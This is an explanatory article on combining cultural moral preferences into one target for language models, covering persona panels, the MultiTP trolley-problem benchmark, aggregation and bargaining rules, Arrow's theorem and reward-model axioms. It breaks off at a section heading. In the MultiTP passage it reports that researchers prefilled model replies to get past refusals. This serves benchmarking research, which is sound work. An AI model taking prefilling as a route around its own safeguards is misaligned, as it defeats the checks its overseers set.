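# Combining cultural moral views into one target for AI systems, and the effect of the anchor persona

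## What is combined, and what an anchor is

Combining cultural moral views means turning the moral judgements of several groups into one judgement that an AI system can act on. The task arises because companies deploy the same large language model, a program that generates text, in many countries whose people have different moral preferences. Researchers usually describe each group briefly in writing, ask the model to answer as a person who fits the description, and merge the answers with a formula. Some also add an anchor, an extra member that represents no subgroup, to steady the merged answer. An anchor can represent a whole population or an ethical doctrine such as utilitarianism, or it can be the model's default answer.

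The standard example is a self-driving car whose brakes fail and that will hit either a boy or an elderly man. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) put dilemmas like this to people around the world through an online game and sorted countries into three clusters by their answers. KQED reported that the preference for sparing the young was much stronger in the "Southern" cluster, which includes Latin America and France, than in the "Eastern" cluster, which includes many Asian and Middle Eastern nations. Both clusters prefer to spare the boy, but a car that always does so fits a population with a strong preference better than one with a weak preference.

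The car still has to take one action, and it cannot spare the boy in proportion to people's preference for him. Without information about the country, a model will behave the same way in Lima and in Tokyo. Awad and colleagues argue that people need to agree beforehand on how to settle such cases, even if they turn out to be rare. Giving each country its own setting does not remove the problem, because people within a country disagree too.

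### From a persona to a probability

A persona is a prompt that tells a language model to answer as a described kind of person. In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) build personas from the World Values Survey (WVS), an international survey of values whose individual answers are public. For each country and age band, they average the answers on ten topics, including religiosity, trust in strangers and national pride. They use fixed cut-off points to turn each average into a phrase, then put the phrases into a template. Because the description combines averages, it may not match any real person. The young American persona is "moderately religious", has "a guarded attitude toward strangers" and is "moderately proud" of the country. The prompt ends by telling the model to weigh any moral dilemma through these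 values.

A panel is the set of personas whose answers go into one decision. Dao-Sy and colleagues' method, DISCA (Disagreement-Informed Steering for Cultural Alignment), uses four personas per country and leaves the model unchanged.

Combining answers requires knowing how strongly the model favours each choice. Suppose the model must reply with the letter A (spare the elderly man) or B (spare the boy). Before it produces a letter, it computes a numerical score, called a logit, for each. The decision gap is the score for B minus the score for A. The model favours sparing the boy if the gap is positive and the elderly man if it is negative, and the size of the gap shows how strongly. The base gap is the decision gap when the model is given no persona.

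A formula then turns the gap into a probability of sparing the boy:

p = sigmoid(gap / T) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap / T))

T is the decision temperature, which Dao-Sy and colleagues set at 0.5. A higher temperature moves every probability closer to one half but never changes which option is more probable.

In an invented example, the base gap is 1.0, so p = sigmoid(2) = 0.88. Young, middle-aged and older personas produce gaps of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.3, which average 0.2 and give p = sigmoid(0.4) = 0.60. The panel still spares the boy, but much less firmly than the bare model. If the older persona's gap were −1.2 instead, the average would fall to −0.1 and p to 0.45, and the system would spare the elderly man even though two of its three personas would spare the boy.

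Models can also favour an option because of its position in the list. Dao-Sy and colleagues therefore pose every dilemma twice, with the options swapped the second time. They then reverse the sign of one gap and average the two, which cancels any constant bias toward one position.

### How MultiTP scores a model

A model's choice between one boy and one elderly man reveals little about its general habits. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) introduces MultiTP, a test that presents the Moral Machine dilemmas as text. It has 460 short vignettes, each with two groups of one to five characters drawn from 18 types, such as a girl, a female doctor, a homeless person or a dog. The researchers translated the vignettes into 107 languages with Google Translate and presented each one in both option orders, for 98,440 in all. Because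 safety training makes many models decline such questions, the researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, up to the words "it should save", and had the model continue from there.

Most vignettes contrast the two groups on only one of six attributes: species, number of lives, gender, age, fitness or social status. For each attribute, Jin and colleagues record the share of cases in which the model spares humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the elderly, the fit over the less fit, or people of high status over those of low status. A share of 0.5 means no preference, and a share of 1 means the model always spared the first group in the pair. The six shares make up the model's profile.

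The human preferences come from the Moral Machine as average marginal component effects (AMCEs). An AMCE measures how much one attribute changes the chance of being spared. Awad and colleagues computed it as a difference between probabilities. Worldwide, the probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing older ones. Dao-Sy and colleagues convert this difference, which can range from −1 to 1, to a rate between 0 and 1 with the formula (1 + AMCE) / 2, so 0.49 becomes 0.745. They also use the name AMCE for the model's rate, which they obtain by averaging the probabilities p over all scenarios for an attribute. Jin and colleagues count choices instead. The two methods can give very different results. For example, a model that slightly favours the young in every vignette gets 1.0 by counting and perhaps 0.55 by averaging.

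The misalignment score (MIS) is the straight-line distance between the model's profile and the human profile, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences on the six attributes. It ranges from 0 to √6 (about 2.45), and lower is closer. Because the differences are squared, one large miss raises the score more than several small ones that add up to the same total. For example, a model that is off by 0.15 on every attribute scores 0.37, while a model with the same total error that is off by 0.1 on five attributes and by 0.4 on the sixth scores 0.46.

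A low score means that a model's answers are close to the preferences people reported, not that they are morally right. On the age attribute, the worldwide rate of sparing the young is 0.745. A model that always spares the young misses this rate by 0.255, while one that chooses at random misses it by 0.245. The random model is slightly closer, even though the first model sides with the majority every time. Models can therefore lower their score by giving less extreme answers, a weakness that Dao-Sy and colleagues acknowledge.

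It is also unclear whether the reported preferences should be a target. Jin and colleagues call the human data descriptive and write that it cannot and should not prescribe how a system acts. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving proposed prohibiting any distinction by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues note that this clashes with the public's strong preference for sparing children, so a car that obeyed the German rule would depart from the Moral Machine answers on age. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) dispute that people want unequal treatment at all. They attribute the apparent preference to the trolley-type format of the questions, based on several studies with a revised format. If they are right, the misalignment score partly measures an effect of the question format.

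### Within one country, or across all of them

Combining cultural views can mean two different tasks. The first is to combine groups within a country, such as three age cohorts, into a target for that country. Brazil and Japan can then end up with different answers, and researchers can check each answer against what people in that country reported. DISCA does this separately for each country. The second task is to combine countries into a single global target. Good results on the first task are not evidence about the second, because the first doesn't require resolving conflicts between countries such as Brazil and Japan.

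Computing a global target also requires deciding how much weight to give each country or language. Jin and colleagues weight each language by its number of speakers in their headline score, so Chinese and English count for far more than Icelandic. Dao-Sy and colleagues give twenty countries equal weight when they average their results. These weights only affect average scores, but the same choice would matter more for a global target. Survey data cannot show whether it is fairer to weight countries equally, which gives a citizen of a small country much more influence than a citizen of a large one, or by population, which lets a few large countries decide most cases.

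Metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what makes them true, affects which job we should want a combination of moral views to do. *The Relativistic Car*, an article on metaethics and self-driving vehicles, describes a case in which most people in culture A believe an action is right and most people in culture B believe it is wrong. Relativism implies that the action is right for members of A and wrong for members of B, while universalism implies that it is right for both or wrong for both, whatever either culture believes.

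National targets are therefore compatible with relativism. A universalist, however, need not favour the global average, because an average of what A and B believe still only describes beliefs, and a universalist holds that beliefs do not make an action right. A universalist may even accept national targets for practical reasons since, as Awad and colleagues point out, citizens who reject the ethics programmed into a car can refuse to use it.

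### What can serve as an anchor

An anchor persona is a panel member included to steady the consensus rather than represent a subgroup. The simplest kind represents the whole population. DISCA's fourth persona, which Dao-Sy and colleagues describe as a "demographic anchor", pools the survey answers of all age groups in a country. How much an anchor adds depends on how much it differs from the rest of the panel. In the American panel, the pooled persona has the same ten value descriptions as the middle-aged one and differs only in having no stated age. Unless stating an age changes the model's answers, adding this anchor is close to counting the middle-aged persona twice.

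A universal anchor instead represents the same ethical doctrine in every panel. For example, the Brazilian and Japanese panels might both include the same utilitarian persona.

The remaining candidate is the model's own default. It requires only the base gap, not a survey or a doctrine. DISCA also blends the base gap with the average of its four personas, and gives the base gap more weight when its internal search becomes unreliable.

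In the invented panel above, the three cohort gaps were 0.6, 0.3 and −0.3, with an average of 0.2. Adding a population-wide anchor with a gap of 0.2 leaves the average unchanged, so the probability of sparing the boy stays at 0.60. Adding a doctrine that is indifferent between one life and another, which has a gap of 0, lowers the probability to 0.57. Adding the model's default, which has a gap of 1.0, raises it to 0.69. None of these anchors reverses the decision, because under plain averaging a fourth member has only a quarter of the weight. An anchor could reverse the decision if the cohorts' gaps nearly cancelled out.

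A universal anchor also brings the targets of different countries closer together. Suppose the cohorts of one country average 0.8 and those of another 0.2, a difference of 0.6. Adding the same anchor, with the same gap, as the fourth member of both panels shrinks the difference between the two national targets to 0.45, whatever the anchor's gap is. Somebody who wants countries to converge may welcome this, but it works against the aim of matching each country's own reported preferences.

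The literature uses the word "utilitarian" for a moral doctrine, a test attribute and a formula. The doctrine is that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. In MultiTP, "utilitarianism" is the attribute that records how often a model spares more lives rather than fewer. Dao-Sy and colleagues call a step in their formula utilitarian because it averages the panel members' gains and losses. This step doesn't require the members to be utilitarians, so it can merge the answers of four devout traditionalists. A panel that includes a utilitarian persona can decide by majority vote instead.

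A moral doctrine may also give no guidance on some attributes. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, a study that scored 51,122 Moral Machine respondents against several moral theories, left out social status, gender and fitness, three of MultiTP's six attributes, because the theories it tested do not distinguish people on those grounds. A utilitarian could still argue, for instance, that a doctor will go on to save others, but utilitarianism alone does not settle the matter. When a model with a utilitarian persona has to choose between a woman and a man, it must either stay near a gap of zero or fall back on tendencies unrelated to utilitarianism.

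### The default is not neutral

The MultiTP results are evidence that a model's own answer is not a neutral starting point, which makes it less attractive as the anchor. Jin and colleagues tested 19 models, all from 2024 or earlier, and only Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B had misalignment scores below 0.6. Even a score of 0.6 means an error of about 0.245 on every attribute if the error is evenly spread. GPT-4o Mini did worst, largely because it gave all-or-nothing answers where people are divided. The poorly aligned models tended to favour women, the young and people of high status more than human respondents did.

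A model's default also varies by language. Llama 3.1 70B, the best of the 19 models, scored 0.38 in Chinese and 0.68 in Spanish. Most of the 19 showed no significant link between their score and a language's number of speakers, so the gap does not follow the familiar pattern of models doing worse in less common languages.

These figures are only weak evidence about countries, because the human answers are grouped by country and the model answers by language. Mexico and Spain, for example, are both compared with the model's Spanish answers. Jin and colleagues offer a way to compute national scores but do not use it in their main analysis. Dao-Sy and colleagues did score by country, testing seven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on twenty countries. Before any correction, average misalignment ranged from 0.40 to 0.85. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable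 because the studies compute a model's preferences differently, but both show models differing substantially from the human answers.

It is unclear whether newer and larger models will drift toward neutrality by themselves. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models come closer to human preferences on the Moral Machine's crash dilemmas, following a power law. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found the opposite trend using a survey based on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into a handful of basic kinds. The models relied on different foundations from one another and from a nationally representative human sample, and the differences grew as the models became more capable. Both results may be right, because crash dilemmas test a narrow set of trade-offs, and a model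 could learn to match people on those while its broader moral concerns move away from theirs.

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open-weight models on moral questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, and examined both their verdicts and their reasons. On a benchmark with reference answers from native speakers of each language, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi, where 1 is perfect agreement. Their reasoning varied much less across languages. The researchers sorted the models' explanations by ethical framework, and utilitarianism ranked first in five of the six languages, with between 0.38 and 0.56 of the total weight. In Hindi, deontology, the view that morality rests on duties and rules, ranked first with 0.38.

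The finding on frameworks rests on less evidence than the one on verdicts. It comes from the explanations of one model, Qwen-3.5-27B, and a second language model sorted them by framework. A human expert checked 40 explanations, in English and Hindi only, and agreed fairly well with the sorting. An explanation also doesn't prove what caused a choice. Still, if the finding holds more widely, a designer who uses the default as the anchor may be adopting a doctrine without choosing it, and a different doctrine when the prompt is in Hindi.

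A utilitarian persona could still change the choices of a model that already gives utilitarian explanations by default, because such a model may not choose to save the larger group. Dao-Sy and colleagues found that, in all twenty countries, Llama-3.3-70B spared the larger group less often than people do, even after their method had reduced the error. Farid and colleagues sorted explanations from a different model, so the two results do not contradict each other.

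## Theory: how different rules combine the same moral views

An aggregation rule is the formula that combines a panel's answers into one, and two reasonable rules can produce opposite decisions from the same answers. Suppose four personas face the choice between the boy and the elderly man. Three favour the boy, each with a decision gap of 0.5, and the fourth favours the man with a gap of −1.0. At a decision temperature of 0.5, each of the three would spare the boy with probability 0.73, and the fourth with probability 0.12. Dao-Sy and colleagues designed part of DISCA for panels like this, because a plain average can hide one cohort's strong objection.

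In the table below, gᵢ is the gap of persona i, N is the number of personas and T is the decision temperature. vᵢ is the variance of persona i's gap across different wordings of the same question. The two bargaining rows assume a base gap of 1.0.

| Rule | Formula | Combined gap | Probability of sparing the boy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of gaps | (g₁ + … + g_N) / N | 0.125 | 0.56 |
| Mean of probabilities | average of sigmoid(gᵢ / T) | 0.16 (implied) | 0.58 |
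| Median | middle gap in sorted order | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| Majority vote | the sign that most gaps share | none | boy wins, 3 to 1 |
| Inverse-variance weighting | Σ(gᵢ / vᵢ) / Σ(1 / vᵢ) | 0.38 or −0.36 | 0.68 or 0.33 |
| Smallest maximum distance | (highest gap + lowest gap) / 2 | −0.25 | 0.38 |
| Nash bargaining | gap with the largest product of the personas' gains | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining | gap that gives every persona the same share of its largest possible gain | 0.33 | 0.66 |

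Most of the rules lead to sparing the boy. The smallest-maximum-distance rule leads to sparing the man, because it picks the point that minimizes the distance to the farthest persona's view. That point is −0.25, which is 0.75 away from every persona's view.

Under inverse-variance weighting, the choice depends on the personas' variances. If the fourth persona's variance is four times that of the others, its weight falls and the result is 0.38. If its variance is a quarter of theirs, the result is −0.36 and the choice flips. The rule suits a panel whose members are all noisy readings of one true value. Dao-Sy and colleagues model a country's personas this way, but they assume equal noise for each, so the formula reduces to the plain mean. The rule is harder to justify if the fourth persona represents people who really disagree. A low variance then shows only that the model expresses their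 view consistently, which is no reason to give it more weight.

### Bargaining over the combined answer

The bargaining solutions treat the personas as parties to a negotiation. John Nash proposed one in 1950, and Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky published another in 1975. Both need a measure of each party's gain and a default, which is the outcome if the parties fail to agree. For a language model, the natural default is the base gap. Dao-Sy and colleagues measure a persona's gain by how much closer a candidate gap is to the persona's own gap than the base gap is, and the same measure works here.

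Moving from the base gap of 1.0 to a gap x between 0 and 0.5 gives each of the three personas a gain of x and the fourth a gain of 1 − x. Nash's rule maximises the product x³(1 − x), which is still rising at 0.5. Beyond 0.5 the three personas' gains shrink, so the solution is 0.5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule instead gives each persona the same fraction of the most it could gain without leaving another persona worse off than the default. That maximum is 0.5 for each of the three and 1.0 for the fourth. Setting x / 0.5 equal to 1 − x gives x = 1/3, where every persona gets two thirds of its maximum.

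These results depend heavily on the default. With any base gap between −1.0 and 0.5, no move helps everyone, so both solutions return the base gap. With a base gap of −1.5, they return −0.75 and −0.83, and the car spares the man. A designer who chooses a bargaining rule because it seems fair to the personas therefore also gives the bare model a large influence on the result. DISCA is inspired by both solutions but computes neither. It averages the personas' gains, weighting losses more heavily than gains of the same size, which discourages harm to one persona but doesn't rule it out.

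### Choosing the rule openly

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argue that AI developers already use aggregation rules without choosing them deliberately. Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the people disagree, fitting a single reward model merges their views in a way that nobody has examined. Conitzer and colleagues want developers to draw on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into a collective decision.

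Conitzer and colleagues propose several designs. In one, a jury ranks the candidate answers, and a rule chosen in advance merges the rankings before the reward model is trained on them. Another skips this training. For each prompt, the system generates many candidate answers, simulates evaluators who are representative of the people affected, and returns the answer that wins a simulated vote. A persona panel closely resembles this second design. Conitzer and colleagues add that the rankings could come from ethical principles instead of people, which is the idea behind including a utilitarian persona on the panel.

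Conitzer and colleagues also discuss anonymity, the requirement that swapping two voters' ballots leaves the result unchanged. The mean, the median and majority vote satisfy it, but inverse-variance weighting does not, because its result depends on who holds which view. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether this democratic norm should apply to AI, since some evaluators may be more expert than others or may repeat one another.

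### How much a minority gets

The results of the median and majority vote don't depend on how strongly the fourth persona objects. Its gap could be −0.1 or −10 and the result would be the same. Under the mean of gaps, the objection lowers the probability of sparing the boy from 0.73 to 0.56. How much this helps the minority depends on how the system chooses its action. If it draws the action at random with that probability, the man survives in 44 percent of such cases, but if it always takes the more probable option, he never survives.

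The smallest-maximum-distance rule gives a minority the most protection, but it ignores how many people hold each view. With 300 personas at 0.5 and one at −1.0, it still produces −0.25, halfway between the two positions. Maximising the product of people's utilities is a milder way to favour broad acceptance. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an answer that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but for two people, one from each half, the products are 4 and 3, so the product rule favours the first answer.

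Averaging can also treat a minority unfairly over many decisions. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), by Noothigattu and colleagues, used 18 million pairwise choices by 1.3 million Moral Machine participants to build an automated decision-maker. Their method gives each participant a preference vector, a list of weights on attributes such as age, and averages the vectors. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023), Feffer, Heidari and Lipton assumed two groups, each of whose members all share one preference vector of length 1, and examined how often the averaged vector yields the minority's preferred choice when the groups disagree.

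The minority wins a smaller share of disputes than its share of the population, and the gap widens as the groups disagree on more dilemmas. In their model, a minority of 25 percent wins almost 25 percent of disputes if it disagrees with the majority on one dilemma in six, about 20 percent if it disagrees on half, and only about 9 percent if it disagrees on five in six. This happens because only the direction of the average vector matters, and the minority's shorter vector barely turns the majority's longer one when the two point in nearly opposite directions.

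Dishonest reporting makes the result worse. Whatever vector the minority reports, the majority can report one that makes the average point exactly where the majority wants. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in any pure equilibrium, meaning a pair of reports where neither group can do better by changing only its own. Such an equilibrium exists unless the groups are nearly opposed and close in size. With a 25 percent minority, it exists as long as the groups disagree on less than about 89 percent of dilemmas.

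The theorem doesn't carry over directly to an average of decision gaps. Feffer and colleagues fix the length of every vector, so a group can misstate its direction but can't gain influence by reporting a longer vector. A persona's gap has no such limit, so a single dissenter with a large enough gap can outweigh any majority. Their finding about honest reports is more troubling for panels, because it shows that a formula can look proportional and still give a minority much less than its share.

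They considered two alternatives. Taking the median of each weight separately removes the incentive to lie in their two-group model, but the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Random dictatorship picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. Each group wins in proportion to its size and has no reason to lie, but critics object that the method leaves too much of a momentous decision to chance. The mean of probabilities comes close to random dictatorship. Drawing one of the four personas at random and letting it answer spares the boy 58 percent of the time, the same figure as in the table.

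### What exaggeration can achieve

A rule that responds to the strength of people's views also gives them a reason to exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which three people rate an answer from 0 to 10. Two honestly say 6, and the third thinks it deserves 3. By reporting 0, the third person lowers the mean from 5 to 4, closer to the 3 they wanted. The median stays at 6 whatever the third person reports. The median is strategy-proof here, meaning that lying never helps a person whose only goal is to bring the result closer to their true rating.

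If the fourth persona in the four-persona panel doubles its gap to −2.0, the mean of gaps falls to −0.125 and the car spares the man. The smallest-maximum-distance point falls further, from −0.25 to −0.75, because it depends only on the highest and lowest gaps. The mean of probabilities falls only from 0.58 to 0.55. A persona's probability cannot fall below zero, so even an infinitely negative gap would leave the mean at about 0.55.

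Neither bargaining solution changes in this case, because the fourth persona gains 1 − x whether its gap is −1.0 or −2.0. Bargaining can still be manipulated, though. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the other three personas could claim a gap of 0.6 instead of 0.5 and raise the result from 0.33 to 0.47, closer to what they really want.

Later work on training from human feedback supports the median, but its resistance to lying depends on what the labelers, the people who compare answers, are trying to achieve. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) estimates a reward function for each labeler and takes a cautious median of the estimates. This rule is approximately strategy-proof, and labelers gain nothing by reversing the direction of a preference. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) reaches a less favourable conclusion because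 it assumes that labelers want the system to select their own report. Under that assumption, they all drift toward a common point that may match nobody's real view.

A persona writer who wants a particular outcome can describe one cohort in stronger words. Exaggeration also happens unintentionally. Dao-Sy and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, which found that demographic personas shift a model's moral decisions much more than the same attributes shift people's, and that the difference is largest for political personas. Taking the mean of the gaps carries this exaggeration into the result.

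### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 explains why no rule based on rankings alone is free of serious faults. It concerns rules that take each person's ranking of three or more options and return one collective ranking. Arrow asked for these properties:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Collective rationality:** the result is complete and transitive, so if the group ranks A above B and B above C, it ranks A above C.
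- **Pareto:** if everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's order of A and B depends only on how individuals order A and B, whatever they think of C.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no one person whose strict preferences always become the group's.

No rule satisfies all five conditions for a finite group of at least two people. The theorem matters when a system has to rank three or more options, or when its answers to separate dilemmas have to be consistent with each other. It doesn't apply to a single choice between a boy and an elderly man, because majority vote satisfies every condition when there are only two options (apart from ties).

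Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options, and three well-known voting methods pick different winners from the same ballots. Option C wins under the Borda count, which gives an option a point each time a voter ranks it above another option. Option A wins under instant runoff, which removes the option with the fewest first places and recounts. Option B wins under ranked pairs, which starts from the majority's preference on each pair. Here majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and ranked pairs breaks this cycle by dropping the narrowest majority.

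Rules that use strengths fall outside the theorem because their input contains more than rankings. The mean of gaps is the clearest example. If each persona scores every option, and its gaps are differences between those scores, the averaged gaps are differences between average scores, so they cannot form a cycle. The mean also respects unanimity, has no built-in dictator, and ranks A against B using only the personas' gaps between A and B. Inverse-variance weighting has the same properties as long as the weights are the same for every pair of options.

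Another invented example shows that using strengths is not enough by itself. One persona scores a boy 2, a doctor 1 and an athlete 0. A second scores the doctor 2, the athlete 1 and the boy 0, and a third scores the athlete 2, the boy 1 and the doctor 0. The boy's score minus the doctor's is 1, −2 and 1 for the three personas. The doctor's score minus the athlete's, and the athlete's minus the boy's, also give two 1s and one −2.

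The median gap is 1 for each pair, so the panel prefers the boy to the doctor, the doctor to the athlete and the athlete to the boy. Averaging probabilities gives the same cycle, with a probability of 0.59 at each step. The smallest-maximum-distance rule gives a cycle in the opposite direction. Only the mean of gaps avoids a cycle, and it gives a three-way tie. A designer can prevent cycles under the median by giving each option a single panel score and comparing the scores, but this is a different rule from taking the median gap in each dilemma.

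### Why strengths need a common scale

Averaging strengths makes sense only if a gap of 1.0 means the same thing for every persona. In the four-persona panel, averaging favors sparing the boy as long as the fourth persona's gap is above −1.5. If that persona understates its views, so that its gap of −1.0 should count as −2.0, the decision flips. Without a way to compare the scales, it is unclear which decision the panel supports. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that using strengths does not avoid Arrow's result unless they are comparable between people.

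One model produces the gaps for every persona on a panel, so the gaps share a unit, but gaps of the same size may not mean the same thing. A gap can be large because the described person would care deeply, or because the prompt contains a vivid word that the model responds to strongly. Dao-Sy and colleagues divide the raw scores by a temperature set separately for each moral attribute. Every persona gets the same divisor for a given attribute, so this step cannot correct a persona whose gaps are all too large.

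Such a persona can have close to a dictator's power over the panel, even though the formula treats all members alike. In a group of four, a persona whose gaps are always more than three times as large as each of the others' wins every dilemma in which the other three all oppose it.

One remedy is to divide each persona's gaps by their typical size over many dilemmas. If the fourth persona's gaps are typically 2.0 and the others' are 0.5, the four gaps become 1, 1, 1 and −0.5, and the average rises to 0.625, which clearly favours the boy. But this normalisation assumes that every group cares equally about moral questions overall. If one group does care more, normalising removes that difference, which is the kind of information that made strengths worth using.

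The bargaining solutions partly avoid the problem. They need no common scale of gain, because multiplying all of one persona's gains by ten changes neither solution. In exchange, the result depends on the default, and Arrow's independence condition rules out dependence on a further alternative of this kind.

It is hard to tell from human data how strong a view is, too. The Moral Machine recorded which group people spared, but not how strongly they preferred to spare it. Halpern and colleagues explain that two populations can make the same choices equally often and still differ in the average strength of their preferences, because the curve that turns strengths into choices is not a straight line. For example, in the four-persona panel with the exaggerated gap of −2.0, the mean gap favours the man, but the mean probability of 0.55 favours the boy. Matching how often people choose each option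 therefore doesn't show which option has more total support.

Asking each person more than one question would help measure how strongly people hold their views. With one comparison per person, an indifferent population looks identical to one split between strong and opposite views. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to distinguish them. Each Moral Machine session contained 13 dilemmas, so the raw records may contain more information about intensity than the national averages researchers use to score models.

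### Linked questions and the discursive dilemma

In the discursive dilemma, a group votes on several logically connected claims, and the majority verdicts can be inconsistent even if each member's views are consistent. Suppose three personas judge whether a car may sacrifice its passenger. All agree that it may if and only if two claims are both true: the passenger accepted the risk, and accepting a risk makes a person liable to bear it.

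| | Accepted the risk | Acceptance creates liability | May sacrifice the passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Persona 2 | yes | no | no |
| Persona 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Christian List and Philip Pettit generalised this problem in 2002. They proved that when a set of claims includes two independent claims and their conjunction, no rule can take every combination of consistent individual judgements as input, treat all members alike, treat all claims alike, and always return complete and consistent collective judgements. Conitzer and colleagues cite this work as a warning about naive aggregation.

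In practice, a designer has to treat some claims differently from others. If the panel votes on the premises and derives the conclusion from them, the car is allowed to sacrifice the passenger, and the panel's reasons fit the decision. If the panel votes only on the conclusion, the car is not allowed to sacrifice the passenger, and the decision is the one most members support.

Averaging probabilities avoids the contradiction until the results are rounded. If the personas are certain of their answers, the averages are 2/3 for each premise and 1/3 for the conclusion, which a single reasonable person could hold. The contradiction returns when the system rounds each average to a yes or a no. Averaging gaps can give inconsistent results even before rounding. Suppose each persona is instead 99 percent confident in its yes or no on each premise, and multiplies the probabilities it gives the two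 premises to get the probability of the conclusion. Averaging the gaps then gives about 0.82 for each premise and 0.15 for the conclusion, but if each premise has a probability of 0.82, the conclusion must have a probability of at least 0.64.

The mean of gaps therefore keeps comparisons between options consistent but not degrees of belief in connected claims, and the mean of probabilities does the reverse. A panel that only chooses whom to spare benefits more from consistent comparisons, while one that must also justify its choice needs consistent degrees of belief. The choice between the two rules has hardly mattered on crash dilemmas so far, because their misalignment scores differed by no more than about 0.005 on both models where Dao-Sy and colleagues compared them.

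### Unanimity, and rules learned from feedback

Pareto efficiency, meaning that the rule follows a unanimous panel, seems the easiest property to satisfy. Every rule in the first table satisfies it on a single dilemma, because each result lies between the lowest and highest persona gap or follows the panel's shared sign. Extra steps around the rule can break this property. DISCA mixes each new result with its country prior, whose weight reaches 0.93 by the last of a country's 310 dilemmas. If the prior is 0.1 at that point and a unanimous panel produces −0.5, the mixture is about 0.06. Because the mixture is still positive, the car hits the man even though all four personas wanted to spare him.

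Training can also produce a reward model that violates unanimous preferences. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models that score each answer with a weighted sum of its features against two requirements. Pareto optimality requires the model to rank one answer above another whenever every voter does. Pairwise majority consistency requires the model to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and a weighted sum can produce it.

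The usual way of fitting a reward model can violate both. Developers choose the weights that minimise a loss, a penalty that grows with the model's disagreement with the voters. Ge and colleagues prove that this failure can occur with a broad family of convex losses, including the one in the Bradley–Terry model, the standard model for such comparisons. Their proof uses six answers, three of which are near copies of the other three. All voters prefer one of the copies to its original, yet the fitted model ranks the original higher. The model uses the same weights for every comparison, and the large disagreements between clearly different answers determine those weights, so the tiny difference on which everyone agrees has too little influence.

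The linear form causes the Pareto failure. If each answer can be scored independently, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda scores, and the Borda count always respects unanimity. Ge and colleagues show that every linear rule that uses only the majority preference on each pair also violates Pareto optimality in some case.

Ge and colleagues then construct a rule that satisfies both requirements. It ranks options by how many rivals each one beats in a majority vote, but considers only rankings that a weighted sum can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. They stress that the work is theoretical and was not meant to outperform existing training. It also assumes a fixed set of features, whereas developers often train the features together with the weights.

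Later papers strengthen the criticism and offer partial repairs. According to Halpern and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy showed that the unanimity failure also occurs in reward models richer than weighted sums. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that still uses a weighted sum but violates both requirements less often than linear Bradley–Terry training, on both synthetic and real preference data. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) works on the problem in a setting where the distances between answers can be measured.

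Adding a paraphrase of an existing answer can also change which answer wins under the Borda count, and language models produce many paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others. It depends on a chosen measure of similarity, so someone still has to decide when two answers count as the same.

Another response is to give up the single reward score. Nash learning from human feedback, which is unrelated to the Nash bargaining solution except in name, looks for a way of answering that people would prefer to any alternative at least half the time. For the cycle of boy, doctor and athlete, it would choose each with probability one third. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), by Gölz and colleagues, measures how much average utility a method can lose because it learns only from comparisons. In the worst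 case, the best possible answer has about β/2 times the average utility of the one Nash learning gives, where β is a large number describing how sharply people's choices respond to differences in utility. No method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee a better ratio, and the guarantee for RLHF is worse. Nash learning's guarantee covers only average utility, so it does not protect a minority whose losses are outweighed by the majority's gains.

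## Arguments for a population-wide anchor and for a universal one

Which anchor a panel should have is a moral and political question, so no aggregation rule can settle it. Supporters of a population-wide anchor argue that a system should be accountable to the people its decisions affect, while those who favor a universal anchor hold that some decisions are wrong even when most people approve of them.

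### Answering to the people affected

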